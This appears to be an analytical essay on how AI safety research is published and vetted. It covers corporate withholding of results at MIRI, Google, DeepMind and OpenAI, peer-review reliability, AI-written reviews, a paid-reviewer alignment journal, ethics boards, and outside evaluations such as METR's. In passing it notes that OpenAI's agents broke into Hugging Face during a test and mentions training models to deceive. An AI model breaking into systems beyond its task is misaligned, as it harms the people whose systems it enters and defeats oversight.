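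People who object alone have had mixed experiences. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni, while still employed there, had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. OpenAI evidently tolerated blunt criticism for some time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made his strongest criticism when he resigned in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Resigning let him speak without fear of dismissal, but it ended his access to the models he was warning about.

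## Who decides whether results are published

University researchers can usually release a preprint as soon as they and their co-authors think it is ready, while company researchers need their employer's permission. Some independent institutes also keep results to themselves. These decisions largely determine how much of the research outsiders can check.

### Danger, competition and reputation

An organisation may withhold a result that someone could use to do harm, such as a reliable way to get round a chatbot's safeguards. It may also withhold a result that a competitor could profit from, such as a cheaper training method, or one that would only embarrass the organisation, such as the discovery that its model treats some users unfairly.

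Outsiders mostly see only the papers a company publishes. If they could also see what it withheld, they could often work out its reasons. A company worried about danger would hold back a harmful method even if the paper made the company look good, and might still show the method privately to a rival with the same weakness. A company worried about competition would lose interest in secrecy once its rivals had found the method themselves.

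Safety and commercial reasons for withholding results can also overlap. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This policy also keeps its methods from competitors, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy alone whether the motive is safety or commercial advantage. Danger is the most respectable reason to give in public, but a company that gives it may still be sincere.

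Companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Papers help attract investors and talented researchers, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a literature review with advice for AI companies. A long list of publications is therefore weak evidence that a company publishes its unwelcome results too.

### The safety argument for secrecy

People who defend secrecy on safety grounds usually have something like this argument in mind:

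1. Some results of alignment research also make AI systems more capable.
2. Publication carries those results to competing developers, including careless ones.
3. The harm this does exceeds the benefit of letting outsiders correct and use the results.
4. So researchers should keep such results private.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is at least one good example of premise 1, but it is harder to say how often theoretical work has such effects. Soares (2018), who ran MIRI at the time, used two comparisons in *2018 Update* to explain the thinking there. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so users know how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and a theory of alignment like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery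 of machine learning, which can do so. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, because its consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

This reasoning would justify withholding almost any new mathematics, so researchers need a specific reason to think that a result is more like probability theory. Soares also conceded that the worry matters less if deep learning is already close to producing human-level AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities. The progress of language models since 2018 has therefore weakened the case for keeping abstract theory secret, but not the case for withholding methods of training these models, which a competitor could use within weeks.

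On premise 2, Wasil and colleagues argue that open publication favours the least careful developers. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are cautious, one of the others may be the most likely to use published research to build and release a dangerous system. One objection to withholding results is that competitors may make the same discovery or hire someone who knows about it. Jan Leike, for example, took his plans for AI-assisted safety research with him when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. In such cases secrecy only delays the spread of ideas, though the delay could still be useful.

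Soares also said that MIRI's early results were of little use to anyone else. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. The results' limited use to others is a decent reason not to spend months writing them up. But it does little to support premise 2, because if friendly researchers can't use the results, careless developers probably can't either.

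Premise 3 is the hardest to assess. Suppose the harm from speeding up a dangerous system would be 500 times as large as the benefit of outside correction. If publication has a 1% chance of causing that harm, the expected harm is five times the benefit, and the researchers should keep quiet. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is half the benefit, and they should publish. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten. The estimate also usually comes from the people who made the discovery, who may overrate the discovery's importance.

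Defenders of secrecy can reply that publication is irreversible, while a withheld result can still be published later. Wasil and colleagues think this should count in favour of withholding when the consequences are very uncertain. The drawback of waiting is that other people may spend the time repeating the work. A compromise is to show the result to a few trusted outsiders, who can look for mistakes with less risk of a leak. The argument above leaves out this option, which seems to me its weakest point.

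### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

MIRI told its supporters in April 2017 that it would keep most of its research private, and explained the policy publicly in November 2018. Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from the consequences.

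The policy was meant to help MIRI's researchers think freely as well as to prevent danger. Soares wrote that they had been shying away from ideas they might later regret publishing, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. They had worried about whether an idea was safe before even telling a colleague, and the policy let them put off that question until somebody wanted to publish. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction, its best-known theoretical result, was not dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved no practical engineering.

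The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that his research would be public by default, because he wanted to collaborate with the wider field. MIRI also kept publishing some of its theoretical work, but it warned in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that its public work was not representative of all its research. According to MIRI's review of 2018, the share of research kept private that year was larger than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had expected.

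Secrecy may also have limited what colleagues told each other. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalls being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since the answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Staff were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is one person's contested account, and some readers thought that some secrecy between coworkers was reasonable. If the account is accurate, the instruction worked against the free exchange of ideas that Soares wanted inside MIRI.

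Outsiders' replies to *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) were mixed. One person, who was planning a dissertation on related questions, feared duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Another recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so might give attackers ideas. A third thought the policy very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that only wanted to make progress itself.

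### What secrecy cost MIRI

MIRI expected the policy to make fundraising harder. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, but a cryptocurrency boom had inflated the 2017 total. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of donations in 2017 and 23% in 2018. Other donations rose from roughly $3.4 million to $3.9 million. The number of donors fell by 16%, mainly because MIRI attracted fewer new ones. Having less published work to judge may have deterred newcomers, but the end of the boom could explain the fall just as well.

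By late 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, $4.38 million of it from Open Philanthropy. A large foundation can ask for a private briefing before it gives, but someone donating $100 cannot. The complaint came up again in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, where a reader called withholding most work a poor strategy for raising money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that fear of helping AI development was not the main reason MIRI published no full list of its outputs. The employee said MIRI wanted to be able to try odd projects without justifying each one, and accepted that some donors would go elsewhere.

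When MIRI gave up on its main private research programme in 2020, Soares said he did not know whether the execution was poor, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Other researchers should avoid the theory if it was wrong, but another team might succeed if the execution was poor. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some research areas or why it failed. This was still a problem after MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed its turn to policy and public communication, because anyone taking up the abandoned research would have to start without knowing what MIRI had learned.

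The programme might have failed even if MIRI had published its results. Few outsiders had checked MIRI's work closely even when it was public, and some of those who did had already said they could not see why it would succeed. The MIRI employee who answered the fundraising complaint thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced "(essentially) nothing", but outsiders have no way to judge whether the employee is right.

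### Google and Timnit Gebru

The best-known dispute over a company's control of publication began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru co-led its Ethical AI team and had helped to show that commercial facial recognition worked badly on darker-skinned people, especially women. She and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper discussed the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the internet, and people's tendency to read meaning into fluent output. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

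Google first approved the paper for submission to a conference, then told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, while reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored relevant research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru had asked who had objected and what exactly they had said, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Dean said that Google had accepted her resignation.

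Gebru said that Google had fired her and that she had not resigned. In her account, managers ordered the withdrawal without a proper discussion or a chance for her to answer the objections. She had also just criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities in an email to colleagues, and Google cited that email when it ended her employment immediately. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

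Dean's criticisms may have been correct even if they were not the reason for the order. Authors normally deal with missing references by adding them, and the conference's outside reviewers could have asked for that. The conference accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021. This does not prove that Google acted to protect its reputation, but it makes missing references seem a weak reason to withdraw the paper.

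Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a separate review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. An internal page explaining the review listed reputational problems alongside ethical and legal ones. Dean later acknowledged that the review was confusing, and Google promised clearer rules.

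The affair shows that a company can hire a well-known critic, give her a team, and still stop a paper at the last moment. Many commentators drew a wider conclusion than one dispute can establish. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarises several articles on the affair, including one headed "Google showed us the danger of letting corporations lead AI research".

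### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind used to be unusually open for a company. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former research scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays the main claims that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead. According to the Financial Times, "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth releasing.

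Competition explains the six-month embargo well, because by the end of it a technique may be worth much less to a rival, while a dangerous method would usually be as dangerous as before. But some of the reported decisions had little to do with protecting techniques. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding the work on Google's models looks like a concern for reputation. Withholding the work on OpenAI's could have been about danger or, as one of the scientists explained it, about not appearing to attack a competitor.

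DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said that it gave the affected firm time to fix them before publication. The person also said that the new rules spared researchers from working on papers that the company would never approve. That may well be kinder to the researchers, but it means that some studies now stop before a paper is written.

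The report covered AI research in general, so it does not show how many safety papers DeepMind held back. The company has since published safety work, including its proposal for markets of AI agents. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily. Her company benefits from other people's published research, as do most academics.

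### OpenAI's economic research

If a company withholds a finding that AI will eliminate jobs, the likely reasons are reputation and ordinary doubts about quality, because publishing it would not help anyone build a weapon or help a rival train models. This makes a dispute at OpenAI easier to interpret than most, although the research was about economics rather than safety.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers and a co-author estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on such unwelcome effects, citing four people familiar with the matter. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

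Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message. He argued that OpenAI should build solutions, not only publish research on hard subjects, because it was bringing the technology into the world. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work and studied possible disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI had published a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September.

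Kwon's argument is a reason for a company to do more than publish, but not to publish less. Still, the public evidence consists mostly of anonymous sources and one former employee's judgement. Without seeing the unpublished drafts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed sound findings or declined to release weak ones.

### Comparing the decisions

| Case | Who decided | Criterion | For how long | Appeal |
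|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, from 2017 | Researchers and leadership | Expected safety benefit, weighed against possible help to AI capabilities | Until someone decided to release the result | Researchers could agree exceptions with MIRI |
| Google, 2020 | Research managers | Quality, according to Google; Gebru disputed this | No end date; the authors could remove Google's names | Gebru asked for the objectors' names and comments, and Google refused |
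| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Several members of staff | Mainly competitive value, according to the scientists | Six months for "strategic" papers on generative AI | None reported |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Company managers | Disputed | Not reported | None reported |

In all of these cases, only people inside the organisation decided whether to publish. MIRI stated its criterion most clearly, but it set no time limit on secrecy and, despite its independence from commercial pressure, probably withheld a larger share of its work than the companies did.

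Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and have researchers answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publication. The companies would also keep withheld findings in a private, dated archive. Researchers could later use the dates to prove who had an idea first, which would reduce the pressure to publish quickly for credit. But a board of employees that looks only for catastrophic risks would not help a researcher whose harmless paper embarrasses the company.

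The alignment company Conjecture published its internal policy on dangerous information partly so that others could hold it to account. It had also planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether to release particular work. A larger company could go further and publish how many papers it refused to release each year because of concerns about danger, competition or reputation, without describing any of them. A manager could still label an embarrassing paper dangerous, so an outsider bound to secrecy would have to read a sample of the refused papers.

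## What peer review and ethics review check

In peer review, researchers who took no part in the work judge a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. In ethics review, a board decides whether the plans for a study involving people treat them acceptably, before the study begins. Neither review can replace the other, because how a study treats people doesn't determine whether its conclusions are true.

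### What a reviewer can see

Reviewers usually have only the manuscript and whatever data or code the authors share. They can use these to tell whether the conclusion follows from the argument, whether a proof has a gap, whether the method could have answered the question, and whether the authors overlooked earlier work. In *How AIRA supports peer review*, the journal publisher Frontiers also asks reviewers to consider whether the authors acknowledge the study's limitations and describe their methods in enough detail.

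A reviewer can't check what a paper leaves out. Suppose a safety method has no effect, but has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one test. In ten independent tests, the chance that it appears to work at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the paper reports only a successful test, the result looks unlikely to be luck. The reviewer can ask whether the researchers ran other tests, but has to take their word for the answer. The reviewer also can't repeat an experiment on a model that a company has not released.

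Reviewers can sometimes check the reasoning but not the data. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord published a post arguing that reinforcement learning was near the limit of what it could add to language models. According to The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), he inferred the slope of the trend from redacted charts. A reviewer could check his calculations but would need the original charts to check the slope. In April 2026, The Unjournal, which commissions expert evaluations of research, was still discussing whether to evaluate the post.

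Reviewers don't always check everything they could, either. Algorithmic Learning Theory is a conference on the mathematics of machine learning, where proofs are often the main result. Its *Submission instructions* require authors to include all the proofs that readers need but allow reviewers to stop reading after 12 pages, so an accepted paper can contain a proof that no reviewer has read.

### Journals, conferences, forums and company websites

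| Where the work appears | Who reviews it | How long review takes | What becomes public | What the reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | A few experts whom an editor invites | Months, sometimes years | The paper, sometimes with the reviewers' names | Rarely money; sometimes a credit on the paper |
| Machine-learning conference | A large pool, often including people who submitted papers | About three months from a fixed deadline | The paper; at some conferences also the reviews and rejections | Very little |
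| Workshop | Volunteers whom the organisers recruit | Usually weeks | Often the paper, which the authors can still publish elsewhere | Contact with people in the field |
| Alignment Forum | Any member who takes an interest | Minutes, or it never happens | The post, the comments and the votes | Reputation among other members |
| Company website | Colleagues and managers, sometimes invited outsiders | As long as internal clearance takes | Whatever the company releases | Employees do it as part of their job |

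Academic peer review can take months or years, according to *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025). Some journals set short deadlines. Frontiers' *Reviewer guidelines* give reviewers 10 days for a first report and authors typically 7 to 14 days for revisions. But the editor must first find someone willing to review the paper, which 75% of editors named as the hardest part of their job in a survey cited by the Alignment Journal, a new journal described below.

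Journal reviewers are usually unpaid. FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge*, a campaign for journals that charge neither authors nor readers, cites an estimate that American researchers donated $1.5 billion worth of time to reviewing in 2020.

Conferences have firmer timetables. AAAI required full papers for the alignment track of its 2026 conference by 1 August 2025. Researchers who missed that deadline had to find another conference or wait a year. AAAI planned to reject the weakest papers after six weeks and scheduled the final decisions for 8 November, 14 weeks after the deadline.

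The Alignment Forum has no submission deadline and no formal decision to accept or reject posts. Only approved members can post there, but posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. LessWrong holds an annual review in which members discuss and vote on posts that are at least a year old. The review can reward work whose value took time to become clear, which a conference cannot easily do.

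Forum readers can find errors, as they did when McAleese counted Apart Research twice in his list of safety organisations. But nobody has to read any particular post. The Alignment Journal says that only the most popular work on forums gets deep expert review, and that universities give researchers little credit for providing such reviews. An obscure post with no critical comments may be correct, or nobody may have checked it.

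A paper on a company's website may have had no outside review, but some have had more than a journal would provide. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which is about how small neural networks represent more features than they have neurons, and published their comments with the paper. Some of these researchers had replicated the results, which journal reviewers seldom do. They could do so because the networks were tiny, but outsiders could not have replicated a finding about an unreleased model.

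### How often reviewers agree

The best evidence on the consistency of peer review comes from NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences. In 2014 and again in 2021, its organisers gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the 2021 committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. They estimate that repeating the conference's review would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

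A disagreement rate of 23% is consistent with each committee rejecting about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree about 24, each has accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its list. If both had chosen their 24 papers at random, they would have disagreed about 36 on average. The reviewers did clearly better than chance, but whether a decent paper was accepted still depended partly on luck.

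Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later followed up the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this finding is a reason to treat acceptance as a sign that a paper has no obvious serious fault, not that it is important.

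### Overloaded conferences and machine-written reviews

The three biggest machine-learning conferences now accept more than four times as many papers as in 2019, and reviewers also have to read the rejected ones. At AAAI's 2026 conference, 22,977 submissions went to full review. If each needed three reports and each report took four hours, reviewing them would take more than 130 person-years of full-time work, most of it within a few weeks.

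AAAI responded by testing AI reviews, and the Alignment Journal summarises the results. Each of the 22,977 papers got one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. The pilot took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest differences were in finding technical errors, raising points that people had not considered, and suggesting improvements to the presentation.

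The AI was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. It also nitpicked, wrote too much and sometimes misread the paper. Among reviewers, 46.6% said it caught problems people would struggle to find, while 49.4% said it missed problems people would find. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. These figures reflect opinions, not counted errors, but they suggest that an AI review is a useful addition to human reviews but a poor replacement for them.

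ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, used AI in 2025 to improve human reviews rather than to write new ones. The system checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and privately pointed reviewers to comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. In a blind comparison, people preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the reviews became clearer, but not that the conference made better decisions.

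Reviewers disagree about whether to use language models in reviewing. Before ICML, the third of the big conferences, set its rules for 2026, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to allow the models for understanding papers and polishing text. ICML adopted both policies and matched papers with reviewers accordingly. Even under the more permissive policy, reviewers may not have a model judge a paper for them.

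A harder problem is that authors and reviewers may rely on the same model. If both ask Claude to look for mistakes, both may miss the same one. Two human readers may also share some blind spots, but probably fewer.

Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) propose giving the AI a smaller task, which is to arbitrate when an author and a reviewer disagree. Both sides try to convince the AI, because they argue that following an argument between two experts is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Xu tested this on a real rejection from ICLR 2025 and argued that current models could already follow such an exchange and spot factual errors. One rejected paper is very little evidence, and the more persuasive side may be wrong.

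### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to combine the speed of online publication with the thoroughness of a good journal. Its founders think ordinary journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature and that conferences give too much weight to short-term improvements in what models can do. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI. Authors must release a preprint first, so other researchers can use the work during review.

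The journal's most unusual feature is that it pays reviewers. The Alignment Journal suggested these starting rates:

pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for a reviewer abstract

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who completes a standard review of a 20-page paper within three weeks earns $500 + $100 = $600. A reviewer who completes an excellent review of the same paper within two weeks, with the abstract, earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. At $150 an hour, the rate in Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, these amounts would pay for 4 and 10 hours of work respectively.

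For long papers, these rates reward care more than speed. An excellent rating on a 20-page paper earns the reviewer an extra $500, while taking another week costs her $100. If she cares only about money, she should take the extra week when it raises her chance of an excellent rating by more than 20 percentage points. On a 5-page paper, the rating earns her only $200 extra, so the week would have to raise her chance by more than 50 points.

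The founders admit several risks. Reviewers may quarrel with editors about the quality rating or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may be generous to their friends. Some reviewers, including most who work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept payment, though they could have it donated to charity. Outsiders may also see the scheme as a way for researchers to share out philanthropic money. That suspicion is understandable, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports safety research, also helps fund the journal.

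The organisers tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on mathematical alignment research. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 more for writing the abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, plus one abstract, this came to about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme. Conference deadlines may also explain the prompt reports, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether money improves reviews.

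ODYSSEY provides better evidence for reviewer abstracts, which the journal now calls review summaries. These are short public accounts of an accepted paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. One paper proposed a mathematical model in which an AI system's general abilities appear abruptly once the system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out in his abstract that nothing in the model learns, that the paper does not explain why the abilities appear so suddenly, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. Readers would not have learned any of this from the paper's acceptance by the conference. The organisers had expected arguments with authors over these abstracts, but there were very few.

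The journal keeps reviewers anonymous during review and, if it accepts the paper, publishes their names by default. Careful reviewers therefore get public credit, and those who approve a bad paper may be embarrassed later. But the journal's founders acknowledge that a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected remains anonymous.

The Alignment Journal covers only part of safety research. According to its statement of scope, the editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They will reject benchmark papers without review, and will also reject tests of what models can do, or tend to do, unless the paper offers a theoretical or conceptual advance. They do want negative results, including attempts at formal theory that failed for a reason the authors can explain. The research that MIRI abandoned and didn't publish might have been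 a good fit.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open to submissions from all authors, as planned. At that point its website listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, though researchers can nominate themselves for the remaining places. It is too early to judge whether payment attracts enough reviewers.

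Even if the journal succeeds, its approach would be hard to copy on a large scale. The founders consider it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. At that rate, AAAI would have spent about $69 million on reviewers for its 2026 conference.

### What ethics review covers

American universities call their ethics boards institutional review boards. A board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and checks that people can give informed consent and that the researchers will protect their data. According to Menking and colleagues, academics must submit their plans to the board before they recruit anyone. Many companies have no such board. Nonprofits generally don't either, and they often can't afford to use a commercial one. Menking and colleagues were writing about research on online abuse, but the same kinds of organisation do AI safety research.

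Boards protect the people in a study, not everyone the results might affect. Under federal rules, American boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An academic therefore usually doesn't have to go to the board before training a model to deceive people, if the model is tested only on simulated users. Asking 20 people how much they trust a chatbot does require going to the board, even if it quickly declares the survey exempt. A board would probably not have reviewed the test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the test had no human participants.

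The usual example of a gap in ethics review is a Facebook experiment reported by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014). For a week, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts from the news feeds of almost 700,000 users, and found that this slightly changed how positive or negative the users' own posts were. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, but the university's ethics board decided that the project did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. A leading journal published the paper and later added an editorial expression of concern. The journal's peer reviewers could assess the statistics, but the experiment was already over, so it was too late to ask the users for consent.

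### A survey of safety and ethics researchers

The August 2026 study *Studying People to Study AI* examined why so few AI safety and ethics researchers study people directly. Jessica Bo and five colleagues at Canadian universities surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly attendees of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and found others through social media and searches for prominent papers. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical research, 26 studied AI's interaction with people and society, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on questions of values. About 71% were in academia, and more than 90% were in North America or Europe.

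Researchers in every discipline compared wanted to do more studies with people than they did. They blamed lack of time most, then lack of money and lack of participants. One interviewee had to give up a $300,000 experiment after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Ethics compliance was a much smaller obstacle, averaging about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for time. Technical researchers rated it at 1.6 and those who studied AI and society at 0.67, so ethics compliance may bother researchers most when they are not used to it.

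Ethics approval can still interrupt a project, as one academic complained, but having no review board can be worse. All three interviewees who worked outside academia described the lack of formal ethics review in nonprofits and companies as an obstacle to studying people, especially in risky research. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds student fellowships at universities instead, partly because universities can provide ethical oversight. Three interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

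The sample has other weaknesses. The survey included few company researchers, and people who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in research with human participants. The research team also discloses that it does such research itself. Bo and her colleagues nevertheless warn against "human-washing", or adding participants to a study to make it look rigorous. An ethics board might approve such a study because it puts nobody at risk, and a technical reviewer who doesn't know the methods might not notice how weak it is.

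### Accountability or conservatism?

A good argument for peer review is that the reviewers don't work for the people whose paper they judge. For example, outside reviewers accepted Gebru's paper on language models although Google's managers had objected to it. Reviewers can also make authors admit limitations they would rather not mention. If a company publishes only on its own website, nobody outside it can insist on such changes before the paper appears.

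Critics often complain that reviewers penalise new fields because they prefer familiar methods and questions. Even a slight preference can matter a lot if every reviewer has to approve. Suppose each reviewer has an 85% chance of approving a sound conventional paper and a 60% chance of approving an equally sound unconventional one. If three reviewers decide independently and all must approve, the conventional paper is accepted 61% of the time (0.85³) and the unconventional one 22% (0.6³). If two approvals are enough, the figures are 94% and 65%. Editors can therefore reduce the disadvantage to unconventional papers by requiring fewer approvals, even if the reviewers are no more open-minded.

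The 2005 symposium on machine ethics rejected Hibbard's paper, although he was right about reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because a paper can be right about the future and still be badly argued.

The big conferences now accept hundreds of AI safety papers a year, so they no longer exclude the field as a whole. They may still exclude particular topics, such as AI control, on which they have accepted very few papers. We can't tell without knowing how many control papers they rejected. Researchers may have submitted very few, because many people in the field are content to publish on forums. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* suspected that the AI safety community is itself prejudiced against academic research.

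New venues can be conservative too. The Alignment Journal's editors are currently unlikely to review papers on human-AI interaction or on the ethics and governance of AI, partly because the journal's scope depends on their expertise. The founders also want a modest standard for acceptance, with awards for the best papers. This would make it easier to publish unusual work, but editors would decide which papers become prestigious. The founders concede that authors would find those decisions harder to understand or appeal.

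According to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, The Unjournal commissions independent evaluations of papers and publishes them. It does not accept or reject papers, so an unconventional one can get a critical public report instead of a rejection that nobody sees. The Unjournal mostly covers economics and other quantitative social science, though it includes AI governance, and its team has discussed whether to take on more technical safety research. It still chooses which papers to evaluate, so an unconventional paper that interests nobody may go unreviewed there too.

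## Outside checks on companies' safety claims

When an AI company releases a model, it usually claims, in some form, that it has tested the model and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Peer review is a poor check on this claim because reviewers can't run an unreleased model, and millions of people could be using the model before the review is finished. The claim is also a judgement based on many internal tests and records, most of which the company doesn't publish.

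For example, the section on the risks of automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on private test suites, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the section and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the survey's small sample and coarse questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Unlike a journal reviewer, METR had already seen some of the private evidence through other work with Anthropic.

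### Five questions about independence

Outside evaluation is testing of a company's model or safety claims by people the company does not employ. That alone doesn't make it independent, because a company can influence people who aren't on its staff. Five questions help to show how much influence it has:

1. Who pays the evaluators?
2. Who chooses the tests?
3. What access do the evaluators get?
4. Who may publish the result without anyone else's approval?
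5. Who can act on it?

Limited access can cause even an otherwise unrestricted evaluator to miss dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator limited to 500 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 5,000 runs, the chance falls below 1%.

The usual answers for four kinds of evaluator are below.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Access | Who decides on publication | Who can act |
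|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Mostly donors; companies often give free use of models | The evaluator, within what the company agrees to | Anything from public access to an employee's | The evaluator, often after the company removes confidential details | The company |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Officials | Early access, mostly by voluntary agreement | The institute, within its agreements | The company; ministers can propose laws |
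| Academic researchers | Universities and funders | The researchers | Usually what any customer gets | The researchers | The company, if it responds |
| Commercial auditor | Usually the company under review | The client, within any legal standard | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the client | The client |

METR is the best documented of the nonprofits. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for a review in October 2025. For a wider study of the risks from AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. The four companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial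 control.

Redactions can be fairly harmless if the evaluator explains them. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what was missing from the public version, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that last point, but they know roughly what was left out.

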